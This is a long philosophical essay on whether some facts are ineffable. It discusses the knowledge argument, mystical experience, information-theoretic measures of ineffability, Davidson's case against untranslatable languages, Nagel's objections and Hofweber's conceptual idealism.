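Bats may not have thoughts at all, so a better example is an imagined intelligent visitor with sonar. It thinks and says, "a moth's echo feels like this". We understand every word except the last, which picks out nothing for us. The visitor cannot define "this", because a definition combines concepts that the hearer already has, and it cannot point to an example, because we cannot have the experience.

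This argument shows that there is a thought we cannot have, but it may not show that any fact is impossible for us to state. It also does not support structural ineffability, because "a moth's echo feels like this" just attributes a property to an experience.

### An old fact or a new ability

Loar and others reply to Jackson that Mary learns an old fact under a new concept. Someone who knows that Cicero was an orator, and then learns that Cicero was also called Tully, can think that Tully was an orator. This is a new thought about a fact they already knew. Similarly, "I am having the experience people have when they look at tomatoes" and "I am having this" may state the same fact. If propositions are as coarse as Hofweber takes them to be, the visitor's thought may also be about a fact we can already state, by saying that the visitor has whatever experience it gets from a moth's echo.

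Critics object that someone who gains a new way of thinking about something usually learns a new fact too. Astronomers who discovered that the morning star is the evening star learned that something visible at dawn is also visible at dusk. Mary, too, should learn something about the feature by which she now recognises the experience. Loar answers that a phenomenal concept picks out the experience directly, without relying on a further feature. If so, there is no extra fact about such a feature for Mary to learn, but it is hard to see how she could learn so much about an experience through a concept without learning anything new that is true of it.

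Lewis and Laurence Nemirow think that Mary gains the ability to recognise, remember and imagine red, rather than learning a new fact. Similarly, a person could know every fact about juggling and still be unable to juggle, and we would not conclude that some facts about juggling are ineffable. Their view easily explains why lessons could not help Mary.

Michael Tye objected that people can know what an experience is like without these abilities. Mary may know what a specific shade of red is like while she looks at it, but be unable to tell it from a similar shade a minute later. Loar pointed out that she can also reason with what she has learned: if seeing red is like this, then seeing orange is probably similar. It is hard to see how an ability could be a premise in that reasoning. These objections make the ability view less convincing as a complete account of what Mary gains. According to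 the encyclopedia entry *Knowledge Argument*, materialists all reject Jackson's conclusion but agree very little about where his reasoning goes wrong.

### Knowledge with nothing to state

A. W. Moore takes a similar approach to ineffability in general. In *Points of View* (1997), he holds that some knowledge is ineffable but that no truths are. Knowledge that represents the world as being a certain way has a content that can be expressed. But some knowledge does not represent anything. It is a kind of know-how, which includes knowing how to use our concepts.

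Someone who understands the word "green" can apply it to things they have never seen. They can state many truths about green things, but reciting these would not give that understanding to someone who lacked it. Moore thinks that people who try to put such knowledge into words end up talking nonsense. If he is right, a person can have a real insight and sincerely try but fail to state it, even though there is no fact they failed to state.

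In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argue that know-how is knowledge of facts. Someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way to ride a bicycle, and thinks of that way in a practical manner. This view is a problem for both Moore and Lewis, but it does not imply that the fact known is ineffable. A bystander who cannot ride could state the same fact by pointing to a cyclist and saying "that is a way to ride a bicycle".

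### Mystical experience

Mystical experience may seem a better candidate, since mystics often say that no concept fits it. *Mystical ineffability* (Gäb 2024) defends this claim, first by answering Stephen Katz, who argues that all experience is already interpreted through concepts. Gäb agrees that we do not first see brown stuff and then classify it as coffee. But some drawings can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. When a viewer switches between the two, the concept changes while the lines stay the same, so the concept does not supply everything in the experience. This leaves room for an experience with no concept applied to it.

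Gäb still has to explain why mystical experience would resist concepts. Walter Stace thought it did because the mystic experiences everything as one, whereas concepts need more than one thing to apply to. Gäb replies that someone in a completely dark room sees an undivided blackness and can still call it black. The unfamiliarity of the experience is not a sufficient explanation either. People in love for the first time may have no words for it but find some as they get older, whereas mystics have reported no such progress in more than two thousand years. Gäb takes this as a hint, not proof, that the difficulty lies in the experience itself.

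Gäb's own explanation starts from the mystics' reports that the self disappears. Ordinary experience involves a subject to whom something appears. Gäb argues that without a sense of a subject, nothing appears as an object either, so concepts, which apply only to objects, do not apply to the experience. He says the experience still has content, but the content is no longer an object for anyone, just as two people who divorce still exist but are no longer spouses.

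If this is right, the experience, like Hofweber's photograph, contains no thought that could be true or false. Gäb can still state facts about the experience, such as that it lacks a sense of self. His account may leave out something that matters to mystics, since many claim to have learned a truth. They could have gained know-how of Moore's kind, or reached the truth by reflecting afterwards, but the experience itself could not have contained it.

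Gäb relies heavily on what mystics say about a state they are no longer in. When they remember the experience, they can think about it and apply concepts to it, even if they could not do so at the time. Gäb mentions in a note that a philosopher such as John McDowell might allow them the concept "this experience". The absence of concepts during an experience does not show that no concept could fit it.

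### Ineffability as lost information

Ordinary experiences are also hard to describe fully. Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, a group that includes the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, define ineffability as the information lost between a conscious state and a report of it:

H(X|Y) = H(X) − I(X;Y)

Here X is the state and Y is the report. H(X), the entropy of X, is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the state. I(X;Y), the mutual information, is how much the report reduces that number, and H(X|Y) is what remains. Suppose a person is equally likely to see any of eight shades, four warm and four cool. Identifying the shade takes three questions, so H(X) is 3 bits. If the person says only "warm" or "cool", the report removes 1 bit and leaves 2 bits of ineffability. The same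 formula applies to a neural network that reports on its internal states.

Ji and colleagues suggest that the brain loses information in at least two steps. They model working memory as a system that settles into one of a limited number of stable patterns, called attractors. Many different paths lead to the same pattern, so the pattern does not show which path the brain took. Only the stable pattern is available for speech, and speech loses more information. A message of n characters, drawn from an alphabet of 256, carries at most 8n bits, whereas the state of the brain depends on up to about 100 billion neurons. For example, "I saw a fat cat" leaves out the cat's colour, pose and surroundings.

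*Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) argues that consciousness puzzles us because we are frustrated at losing so much of an experience whenever we try to explain it to others. According to the paper, tens of megabits per second flow through the optic nerve, but conscious report carries at most a few hundred bits per second.

For communication between two people, Ji and colleagues prefer a different measure, K(x|y), the length of the shortest computer program that produces x when given y. Suppose Bob thinks of Beethoven whenever Alice talks about tennis. Each thought then predicts the other, so the first formula gives low ineffability even though the thoughts have little in common. K(x|y) is high because reconstructing Alice's thought from Bob's would take a long program.

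They prove that the average ineffability of Alice's experience for Bob, given her message, is at most the information her message leaves out, plus the length of the shortest program that would turn a description of how Bob's brain works into a description of how Alice's works, plus a constant. If Alice is describing red and Bob has been blind from birth, that program may be very long. Because the sum is only an upper limit, it shows that similar minds will not lose much beyond what the words leave out, but it does not show that very different minds must fail to communicate.

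Ji and colleagues also conclude that experiences are describable in principle, even to a listener who shares nothing with the speaker, because K(x) is always finite. Experiences would then be at most de facto ineffable, like the distances between grains of sand. But this conclusion depends on their model, which treats an experience as a finite list of numbers determined by brain activity. Any such list has a finite description. Someone who thinks such a description leaves out what the experience is like will not accept the model's starting point.

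Suppose Mary had a complete record of Alice's brain while Alice looked at a tomato. On this model, Mary would have lost no information about Alice's experience, yet she still would not know what it is like to see red. Ji and colleagues accept this and say that knowing how a brain should respond to red does not enable Mary's own brain to respond that way, which puts their view closest to Lewis's. Their formula can explain why our descriptions of experience seem so thin, but it cannot settle whether Mary learns a fact, because it measures how well a report identifies a state, not whether the hearer can have a thought with the same content.

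## Davidson's case that an untranslatable language makes no sense

Donald Davidson thought that we only seem to imagine speakers like Hofweber's visitor and the intelligent speaker with sonar, whose thoughts no human being can share. In his view, if we could never translate what a creature says, we would have no reason to think that it was saying anything. His claim is about other speakers, so it allows for facts that nobody could think. But it threatens the honeybee argument, which relies on possible minds that stand to us as we stand to bees.

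### Working out meanings and beliefs together

Suppose an interpreter arrives among people whose language nobody has ever translated. The interpreter can only listen to what people say and watch what is happening around them when they say it. Davidson calls the task of understanding them from this starting point radical interpretation. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), he held that all understanding of another person's speech involves radical interpretation.

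What people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe, and at the start an interpreter knows neither. If the interpreter knew the meanings, sincere statements would reveal the beliefs, and if the interpreter knew the beliefs, the meanings would be fairly easy to work out. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, therefore follows W. V. Quine in using evidence that assumes neither, the attitude of holding a sentence true. We can know that someone accepts a sentence without knowing what it means.

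Davidson's best-known illustration involves two people who speak the same language. Ketches and yawls are both two-masted sailboats, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands. You and a friend watch a ketch sail past, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch and has made no mistake about the boat. You decide whether to attribute a false belief or an unusual meaning to him by asking which would make his beliefs more reasonable overall.

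You can do this because you already understand nearly everything else your friend says. A radical interpreter has no such background, and Davidson argues that they can begin only by assuming that speakers are mostly right, an assumption known as the principle of charity. If people accept a sentence when it is raining and reject it when it is dry, the interpreter guesses that the sentence means "it is raining". Without the assumption, this guess would be no better than guessing that the sentence means "it is sunny" and that the speakers are always wrong about the weather. The interpreter may later conclude that speakers are wrong about particular things, especially where the error is easy to explain, but can recognise an error only against a background of agreement. Davidson thinks we have no alternative to charity in this sense if we want to understand anyone, so it is not a form of kindness.

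Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, shows what charity has to do. An interpreter's theory of Spanish should imply statements like the first of these and not the second:

- "La nieve es blanca" is true if and only if snow is white.
- "La nieve es blanca" is true if and only if grass is green.

Both statements are correct, because snow is white and grass is green, but the second gives the wrong meaning. Charity helps to rule out the second statement because the same words appear in other sentences. If "nieve" meant grass, Spanish speakers who said "hay nieve" in a blizzard would usually be wrong. In Davidson's later wording, as Goldberg paraphrases it, we assume in basic cases that a speaker believes roughly what we would believe in the speaker's place.

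Davidson came to think that charity also reflects how thoughts get their content. In a 1988 essay, reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (Davidson 2001), he argues that our simplest words get their meaning from the things that were present when we learned them. A sentence that someone has learned to accept when there is a fire will usually be true when they accept it. He adds that we have the sense organs we do by accident, and that other senses could have connected our thoughts to the same objects without any important difference in what we believed. A visitor with sonar could then mean by its word for moths what we mean by ours. But this argument does not help us interpret the visitor's "this", because that word picks out an experience, not an object around us.

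All of this makes a good case that an interpreter needs a great deal of agreement with the speaker to get started. The claim that this agreement must extend to everything the speaker can say goes further.

### Schemes as languages

In his 1974 essay, Davidson argues against conceptual relativism, the view that people may have conceptual schemes so different that no translation between them is possible, and that what is real in one scheme may not be real in another. He points out that defenders of this view tend to undermine it. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that the Hopi language contains a metaphysics too alien to match up with English, yet he used English to explain what Hopi sentences say. Davidson makes a similar complaint about Kuhn. Relativists also speak of different points of view, but we can compare points of view only if we can place them in a common space, and if we can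 do that, they are not incomparable.

Davidson identifies a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that can be translated into one another, so speakers of English and German share a scheme. If schemes were separate from languages, a mind with its own categories would have to use a language with a different structure, and we would have to ask which of the two governed its thought. He also denies that anyone could set language aside to compare schemes from outside, because without language they could no longer think. The claim that another scheme differs from ours therefore becomes the claim that some language can't be translated into ours. Translation fails completely if no significant range of the language's sentences can be translated, and partially if some can and some can't.

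Davidson accepts that translation cannot fail completely, but he rejects a very short argument for this conclusion. The argument is that any evidence that we could not interpret some activity would also be evidence that the activity was not speech. He objects that this does little more than make translatability part of the definition of a language. His own argument begins with the link between speech and belief. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honor bright must intend to present himself as believing it, and we could hardly attribute so specific an intention to someone whose words we could not translate. Davidson admits that this is not a proof, because nobody has yet said exactly what the link is.

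Someone might argue that small differences between languages could add up to an untranslatable one. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and a Saturnian can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. The differences would have added up until translation failed. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating anything. The Saturnian might seem to tell us so, but then we would start to wonder whether we had translated the Saturnian's words correctly.

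This reply is too quick. We might have traded and argued with Saturnians for years without any sign of misunderstanding, and one surprising remark would not be a good reason to doubt that we understood them. The remark would be even more credible if Saturnians came back from talking to Plutonians with accurate information about places they had never visited. But Davidson does not mention a problem with the example. If a Saturnian sentence means exactly what a Plutonian one means, and we can translate the Saturnian sentence exactly, then we can translate the Plutonian one too. We could fail to do so only if the translations are loose, or if the Saturnian uses a part of Saturnian that we don't understand. In the second case, Saturnian itself is only partly translatable, so the example becomes one of partial failure.

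### Organising and fitting

A relativist might be able to say what makes something a language without mentioning translation, perhaps by saying that a language is whatever stands in the right relation to the world or to experience. Davidson divides the usual proposals into those on which a language organises the world or experience and those on which it fits them.

Davidson argues that a language can organise the world only if the world already contains separate things to arrange. Organising a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it, and nobody would know how to organise the closet itself, or the Pacific Ocean. A language that deals with the same things as ours will have a lot in common with ours. It may have a word that matches none of our words, but we can discover this only because both languages are about the same objects. Davidson thinks the same is true of experience. Losing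 a button and hearing an oboe are separate, familiar events, and a language that arranged such events would be very like ours. It would also need to talk about knives, railroads and mountains, which are not experiences.

Fitting is a relation between experience and whole sentences. A theory fits our experience if the evidence supports it. A false theory can fit all the evidence collected so far, so the relativist must mean all possible evidence, past, present and future. Davidson says that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory. If my skin is warm, then "My skin is warm" is true when I say it, and we add nothing by saying that it also fits reality. A scheme different from ours would then be "largely true but not translatable".

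As Goldberg notes, critics object that there may be relations other than organising and fitting. One might also doubt that a theory which fits all possible evidence must be true. But someone who believes in ineffable facts can accept Davidson's final criterion, because it describes Hofweber's visitor quite well. The visitor says true things that we cannot translate. The main question is whether we can make sense of speech that is both true and untranslatable.

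### Truth and translation

Davidson thinks we cannot, and his reason comes from the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski proposed a test for theories of truth, called Convention T. A satisfactory theory of truth for a language must imply, for every sentence of that language, a statement of this form:

s is true if and only if p

Here "s" stands for a description of the sentence. If we state the theory in English, "p" stands for the sentence itself if it is English, and otherwise for its English translation. A theory of truth for German must therefore imply that "Gras ist grün" is true if and only if grass is green. Davidson says that Convention T captures our best intuition about how we use the concept of truth. Since the convention relies on translation into a language we know, he sees little hope for any test of a foreign scheme that depends on separating truth from translation.

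Convention T does not seem strong enough to support this. It is a test for theories of truth, not for sentences. If a language has a sentence with no English translation, then nobody can state a satisfactory theory of truth for that language in English. But the sentence may still be true, and someone may be able to state the theory in another language. For example, the simple arithmetic mentioned earlier has no way to write "5 − 7 = −2". People who had only that arithmetic could not state in it what makes the sentence true, but the sentence is still true.

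Davidson could reply that he is talking about what we understand by truth, and that these people would not understand what it meant to call such a sentence true. But we seem to know some general things about truth that don't depend on translation, such as that valid reasoning never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Davidson's own interpreter also relies on a notion of truth before translating anything. Goldberg explains that Tarski assumed translation in order to define truth, and that Davidson reverses this by assuming truth and using it to work out translations. An interpreter who knows that a speaker holds a sentence true, but not yet what it means, has already applied the idea of truth to an untranslated sentence. It is hard to see why that idea should stop making sense if the interpreter never manages to translate the sentence.

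### When only part of a language resists translation

Goldberg thinks Davidson does not need the argument about complete failure of translation, because if we could never recognise a language as partly untranslatable, we could never recognise one as completely untranslatable either.

Davidson returns to the ketch and the yawl in his argument about partial failure. Suppose a community also applies the word we have been translating as "fish" to whales. We can say that they wrongly believe whales to be fish, which we might call a difference of opinion. Or we can say that they are right because their word means any large animal that swims in the sea, which we might call a difference of concepts. Davidson argues that no evidence could force us to choose one description over the other, and that either becomes clearer the more we otherwise share with the community. He concludes that we could never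 be in a position to judge that other people's concepts or beliefs were radically different from ours.

A change in vocabulary does not show that people's concepts have changed. Davidson imagines himself as Minister of Scientific Language, ordering people to stop talking about emotions and thoughts and to talk about states of the body instead. They might obey but use the new words to express the same concepts as the old ones.

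The case of the whales shows that the line between concepts and beliefs is unclear, but it is not much like the case of the visitor. We have two possible English translations to choose between for the whales, but none for the visitor's untranslated sentences. The visitor talks to us easily about most things, so it already shares the background that Davidson requires. Davidson accepts that we can be clear about failures of translation when they are "local enough", but he never says how large a local failure can be. If the visitor's untranslated sentences all concerned one subject, and other visitors responded to them sensibly, we could not reasonably dismiss them as noise. Davidson's reasoning works best against a creature that shares nothing with us, and people who believe in ineffable facts need not imagine one.

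There is also a gap between what we could recognise and what could exist. Goldberg says that Davidson closes it by holding that meaning is public, so an adequately equipped observer could learn everything a speaker means. In the 1988 essay, Davidson says the same of thought. If another creature has states whose contents we cannot discover in the usual ways, he thinks this is because the states are not beliefs, desires or intentions, not because our methods have failed. He says that this follows from what we mean by a system of concepts, not from human limitations.

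But Plutonians could interpret one another. What they meant would then be public among Plutonians, though an observer might need a Plutonian mind to be adequately equipped to interpret it. Davidson needs the stronger claim that human beings are adequately equipped to interpret every possible language, and that claim does not follow from the public nature of meaning.

### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In chapter 6 of *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel calls Davidson an idealist, meaning that Davidson is committed to the view that whatever exists must be something we could conceive. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, calls this view the conceivability thesis. The thesis allows for things that nobody can conceive at the moment, just as someone who has never seen snow may be unable to conceive of it falling but may learn to do so later. Here "we" means everyone whose mental capacities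 are not dramatically better or worse than Nagel's.

As Nagel presents the argument for this thesis, we must use general ideas, such as existence and truth, even to suppose that there is something we could never conceive. His opponents hold that these general ideas apply only to what our more specific ideas of the kinds of things there are can cover. Nagel answers with the people mentioned earlier whose mental age never passes nine. They have ideas of existence and truth, but there is much they will never be able to grasp. One of them could use Davidson's argument to conclude that there are no truths beyond what they can think and say, and would be wrong. Other beings might be as far above us as we are above these people, so we should not trust the argument in our own case.

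Edward objects that this only explains why it is natural to disagree with Davidson. Philosophers who reject a natural view usually have a reason, and Davidson's reason is his appeal to Tarski, which Nagel never discusses. Edward compares Nagel to someone who argues against determinism merely by explaining why people find free will intuitive.

That comparison is not quite fair to Nagel. A parallel case can show that an argument is faulty without showing where the fault lies. If the nine-year-olds could go through every step, including the appeal to Convention T, and reach a false conclusion, something must be wrong with the argument. But it is less clear that their conclusion would be false. Davidson's conclusion is about languages, and these people might speak English. If they concluded that English can express every truth that any other language can, the fact that we know more than they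 do would not prove them wrong.

Edward defends Davidson along similar lines. A child who knows how to play chess watches a game in which one player resigns. The players explain on the board how the other player could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child cannot follow, and tests show that the child will never be able to follow any but fairly simple cases. Yet the explanation uses only concepts that the child has, such as those of a king and a move. A truth can therefore be expressible in someone's language even though that person could never understand it. A shorter restatement, *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist*, separates two claims. Nagel attacks the claim that whatever exists is something one of us could conceive. Davidson holds that every true sentence of another language has a translation into ours, and he could do so while rejecting the claim that Nagel attacks.

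Nagel's nine-year-olds remain a problem for Davidson despite this defence. In the restatement, the child's problem is that the explanation is too long. For Hofweber that would be a shortage of memory, and the truth would be at most de facto ineffable. Davidson can accept truths like that, but he still has to deny that another language could express truths for which we lack the concepts, and the nine-year-olds lack concepts. If their language includes only words that they could learn to use, then adults can say things that have no translation into it, and their conclusion is false. We could instead count every English word as part of their language, including words that none of them could ever understand. But that would be odd for Davidson, because he thinks that what people mean by their words depends on how they use them.

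Timothy Williamson presents a similar problem with superintelligent Martians, whose language is largely beyond human understanding. According to Mantykoski's *Untranslatable Languages* (2006), Williamson concludes that theses like Davidson's are a kind of relativism because they make truth depend on human abilities. Mantykoski defends Davidson by separating intelligence from rationality. Charity requires us to treat speakers as rational, but it allows them to be cleverer than we are. This may explain how we could recognise the Martians as thinkers, but it does not show that we could translate everything they said.

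### Whether the view is idealist

Davidson may be wrong about translation without being an idealist. In *Has Nagel uncovered a form of idealism?*, Edward takes idealism to be the view that there could be no world without minds. He points out that the conceivability thesis has two readings. It may mean that nothing exists unless we are around to conceive of it, which is plainly idealist. Or it may mean only that everything is of a kind that we could conceive of while we exist, in which case mountains and foxes could outlast us. Davidson can say that there was a time before any minds existed, and that we can now state all the truths about it.

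This fits the end of Davidson's 1974 essay, where he insists that truth is objective and that giving up the division between scheme and world puts us back in direct touch with familiar objects. Nagel (1999), in *Davidson's New Cogito*, described Davidson's answer to scepticism as an attempt to show that we could never be trapped inside our own minds.

But Nagel's original complaint does not depend on the label. Thomas, in *Interpreting Nagel Mind and Cosmos*, describes it as a complaint about cutting reality down to our size, and says that Nagel also makes it against physicalists. Someone can cut reality down in this way, as Hofweber does, without holding that minds create the world.

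It is not clear that Davidson limits reality even in this way. His argument covers only truths that some speaker's language could express, so it does not apply to a fact that no possible speaker could state. He prefers to talk about true sentences and thinks we can explain truth better without mentioning facts. His argument would count against every ineffable fact only if we added something like Gäb's assumption that every proposition could be represented by some possible being.

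### What "translatable" allows

Davidson's thesis must allow that we may need to learn new words and concepts before we can translate a language. If "translatable" meant translatable into our language as it is today, the thesis would be false of many ordinary languages. Ancient Greek, for example, had no way to say that a computer had crashed. Davidson says that we can explain and understand the differences between cultures and periods "with sympathy and effort", and he rejects the idea of a scheme "forever beyond our grasp". Kuhn could agree with much of this, since he thought that we can learn concepts for which our own language has no equivalent.

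Once we allow for learning, the thesis depends on how much humans can learn, and we cannot work that out from Convention T or the principle of charity. The nine-year-olds cannot learn what they are missing, however sympathetic they are and however hard they try. Davidson could avoid this problem by allowing our minds to improve as well, but then some facts could still be ineffable for minds like ours, as with the enhanced brain considered earlier.

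Learning also makes it harder to identify schemes with languages. Davidson concludes that there are no alternative schemes because there are no untranslatable languages. *In defence of a Dogma* (*Ratio*, 2004) offers counterexamples to this step and argues that it rests on an equivocation. The step could fail if, for example, two communities classify illnesses very differently but each can learn the other's terms and add them to its own language. Their languages are translatable in the generous sense, which allows for such additions. Yet before that learning the communities had different stocks of concepts, which is what people usually mean by different conceptual schemes. If we count as translation only what each language can do with the words it already has, the schemes still differ, but some of the sentences are also untranslatable. Davidson's conclusion follows only if we use the generous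 sense for languages and then overlook that we have done so when we turn to schemes.

Davidson also denies that the translatability of all languages would show that everyone shares a single scheme. He thinks that if we cannot make sense of schemes being different, we cannot make sense of their being the same. Goldberg is not convinced, because we can talk about the set of all logically possible worlds even though there could be no other such set to compare it with. Similarly, we could pick out the set of all languages by contrasting them with noises that are not language. An interpreter already has to draw that contrast to decide whether there is anything to translate.

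## The case that every fact can be stated, from what "every fact" means

Hofweber reaches a conclusion similar to Davidson's, but he argues from what English speakers do when they talk about facts, rather than from what it takes to interpret a speaker. He thinks all four of his own arguments for ineffable facts rely on a hidden and probably false assumption about such talk. Whether the assumption is false is largely an empirical question about language, and philosophers of language disagree about it.

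### What a "that" clause does

In "Fred believes that snow is white", the word "Fred" picks out a person. According to externalism, "that snow is white" also picks out an entity, a proposition, and the sentence reports a relation between Fred and that proposition. On this view, propositions are part of reality in much the way that people are, and some of them may be beyond our reach.

According to internalism, the clause specifies what Fred believes without naming a thing that he believes. Hofweber points out that "that snow is white" is a clause, like "whether she ate it", and that clauses don't look much like names. They don't always behave like names either. If "that my mother will reject me" named a proposition, we should be able to replace it with "the proposition that my mother will reject me". But the replacement changes the meaning, because someone who fears that his mother will reject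 him is worried about his mother, not about a proposition.

The best evidence for externalism is an inference. If Fred believes that snow is white, then Fred believes something, so it seems there must be a thing he believes. Hofweber replies that we make the same inference where no such thing exists. His daughter wants a unicorn, so she wants something, even though there are no unicorns and she has no particular one in mind.

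### Two readings of "something" and "everything"

He concludes that words like "something" have two readings. On the external reading, "something is F" is true if at least one thing that exists is F. On the inferential, or internal, reading, "something is F" follows from any sentence of our language that has another suitable expression in place of "something", whether or not that expression names anything. This is why "she wants something" follows from "she wants a unicorn".

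The sentence "everything exists" is true on one reading and false on another. On the external reading, it means that each thing there is exists, which is hard to deny. On the inferential reading, it implies every sentence we get by replacing "everything" with a suitable expression. One of these is "Santa exists", which is false, so "everything exists" is also false on this reading.

We still need to know what makes a sentence true on the inferential reading. Suppose only three expressions, a, b and c, could take the place of "something". Then "something is F" would support the right inferences if it were equivalent to "a is F or b is F or c is F". Likewise, "everything is F" could be equivalent to "a is F and b is F and c is F". English has infinitely many suitable expressions, so the real lists are infinitely long. Other truth conditions would support these inferences too, but Hofweber argues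 that his are the simplest and takes that as a reason to think they are the right ones.

### How the effability thesis becomes true

The argument now takes only a few steps:

1. The effability thesis is the claim that every fact is effable.
2. If internalism is true, the clauses we use to state facts name nothing, so "every" has its inferential reading here.
3. The thesis is then equivalent to a conjunction with one part for each sentence of our own language.
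4. Each part is true, so the thesis is true.

In symbols, the conjunction is:

⋀ (if it is a fact that p, then that p is effable)

The sign ⋀ joins all the parts with "and", and each part replaces "p" with a different English sentence. One part is "if it is a fact that grass is green, then that grass is green is effable". This is true because "grass is green" states the fact. Every other part is true for the same reason, since it contains an English sentence that states the fact in question. A fact that English could not state would never appear in the conjunction.

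This formula is too simple, because it ignores words like "it". If John said that it is pink, then John said something, whatever "it" refers to. It might refer to an object for which English has no name. Hofweber therefore puts quantifiers over objects, with their external reading, in front of the conjunction. Leaving out the "if" clause for brevity, the corrected formula is:

∀x₁, x₂, … ⋀ (that p[x₁, x₂, …] is effable)

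Here p[x₁, x₂, …] is an English sentence with any number of gaps for objects. The thesis now includes the claim that, for every object x, the proposition that x is pink is effable. Hofweber's notion of ineffability already lets us refer to any object, so the corrected thesis is true in the sense that matters to him, and the counting argument does not threaten it.

The gaps let us state more facts than they might seem to. Nobody in 1800 had a word for quarks, but someone who could refer to one quark could have said of another object that it was the same kind of particle. If we divide facts coarsely enough, this may state the same fact as "that is a quark". Access to objects can therefore give us access to some properties as well. It cannot give us a new form of sentence, because every sentence in the formula already has a form that English allows. For structurally ineffable facts, the argument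 therefore depends entirely on the inferential reading.

### What superior aliens could do better

If the argument works, we can represent every fact, so no alien or god can represent more facts than we can. The honeybee can still represent fewer. Hofweber allows that aliens might have better spaceships and might easily conquer the Earth. He also admits that we have a strong sense that we could be to them as the bee is to us, but he thinks an argument should count for more than that feeling.

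Internalism also removes the need to explain why our abilities happen to match the facts, because on this view the facts are not a separate domain for our minds to match. For the same reason, evolution may have fixed how we think without limiting which facts we can represent.

The aliens might think something that we would like to translate as "these primitive creatures don't get all the facts". Hofweber says that if their thought is true, this translation must be wrong, because "all the facts" is our phrase and we do get all the facts.

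### Truth* and content*

An obvious response is to ask the question without using the word "fact". Sentences are physical marks or sounds, so we can use the external reading to ask whether the aliens have sentences we could never translate. Hofweber answers that a sentence can express a truth only if it has a content, and that we can express every content. On his view, alien marks that we could not translate even in principle would have no content, so we would miss nothing by failing to translate them. He thinks that asking about truth instead makes no difference, because anything true must have a true content.

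We might then drop the words "truth" and "content" and suggest that the aliens have something else, truth* and content*, that matters to them as truth and content matter to us. Hofweber accepts that we may lack these things. But content* is not content, so he thinks that lacking it, like lacking the aliens' spaceships, would not limit what we can represent conceptually.

This looks like a change of label, and Hofweber (2022) gives a fuller answer in *Inescapable concepts*. He calls a concept inescapable for a thinker if it could never be rational, by that thinker's own standards, to replace it with another for the purpose of inquiry. Drugs or hypnosis might still remove it. The concept of what one ought to do is a good candidate. Suppose a replacement concept, ought*, is such that what we ought* to do sometimes differs from what we ought to do. If we thought about what we ought* to do instead,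 we would sometimes do things we ought not to do, which is a reason not to switch.

He thinks that the concept of a fact may be inescapable too. Inquiry aims at truth, and truths correspond to facts. If we replaced facts with facts*, we would have to replace truth with truth* and inquiry with inquiry*. We would then no longer be trying to find out what we set out to find out.

The aliens might start with the concept of a fact* and find it equally inescapable. Each side might then seem rationally bound to the concept it started with. Hofweber responds with the immanent stance, on which we set the goal of an inquiry by asking a question in our own concepts. The answer depends on the world, but nothing about the world requires us to describe it in any particular terms. When we ask whose concepts are better, we are asking which are better for finding out the truth, and by that standard ours are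 better than concepts suited to finding truth*. On the opposing transcendent stance, reality sets the goal before anyone asks a question.

This is a good reason to keep asking about facts, but content* could still be important. The aliens might have internal states that respond to evidence, combine in reasoning and guide action as reliably as our beliefs do, even though no human could have states that play the same role. We can describe this possibility in English, and the argument does not rule it out. Hofweber can deny that such states have content, but someone who believes in ineffable thoughts might reply that these states are what they meant all along.

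In *Neo-Hegelian Idealism*, Richardson (2025) doubts that the concepts of truth and fact are inescapable. He argues that these concepts are products of history, and that we cannot escape certain functions, which different concepts have served at different times. If he is right, truth* might serve the same function for the aliens that truth serves for us, which would make it harder to treat content* as irrelevant to what we can represent.

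### Constraining the facts without making the world

Hofweber calls his view conceptual idealism. Idealists hold that minds have a central place in reality, and the best-known way to defend this is to say that minds somehow make the world. He rejects that claim because the world existed before people did. Saying that we would have experienced dinosaurs if we had been around does not explain how there could have been dinosaurs when we weren't.

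Hofweber separates two ways in which facts might depend on us. Facts are truth-dependent on us if we are responsible for which of them obtain. A few are, such as the fact that the Greek economy is in crisis, but most are not. Facts are range-dependent on us if the range of facts that could obtain at all is tied to what human beings can represent. Conceptual idealism is the view that, apart from those few obvious exceptions, facts depend on us only in this second way, so that our minds "constrain, but do not construct" them, as Hofweber writes in his 2023 book.

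If internalism is true, facts are not things, so they might depend on us in a general way even if things do not. On this view, the phrase "the fact that snow is white" does not name anything. Hofweber concludes that no object is that fact, although snow is still white. He compares this to discovering that there is no such thing as the Nothing, which we can do just by noticing that "nothing" is not a name.

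"Depends" is an odd word here, because Hofweber denies that there would have been fewer facts if human beings had been less intelligent. We would just have represented fewer of them. The dependence consists in a guaranteed match between the facts and what we can represent, and internalism's explanation of that match. Someone could accept both and still think that the name "idealism" overstates them.

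### Whether this is a victory in words only

Hofweber says he worries as much as anyone that this argument is just a trick. In a 2025 review of Hofweber's book, Matti Eklund says that the case for idealism is mainly a linguistic argument, and that much of the book defends this way of arguing.

The argument might resemble that of a man who claims to own everything because he uses "everything" only for his own possessions. Hofweber replies that this man restricts "everything" to some of the things there are, and that the inferential reading does not. We use "everything" to draw conclusions in our own language, so the sentences it covers belong to that language.

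Hofweber also distinguishes shallow results, which answer a question as someone happened to ask it, from deep ones, which answer a question that no similar question could improve on. His example is numbers. If "four" works like an adjective even in "the number of Jupiter's moons is four", then it names nothing, and he infers that the number four does not exist. This result might be shallow, because there could still be number-like objects that we should have asked about instead. To show that it is deep, he argues that the concept of number is inescapable. For the effability thesis to be deep, the concept of a fact must be inescapable too.

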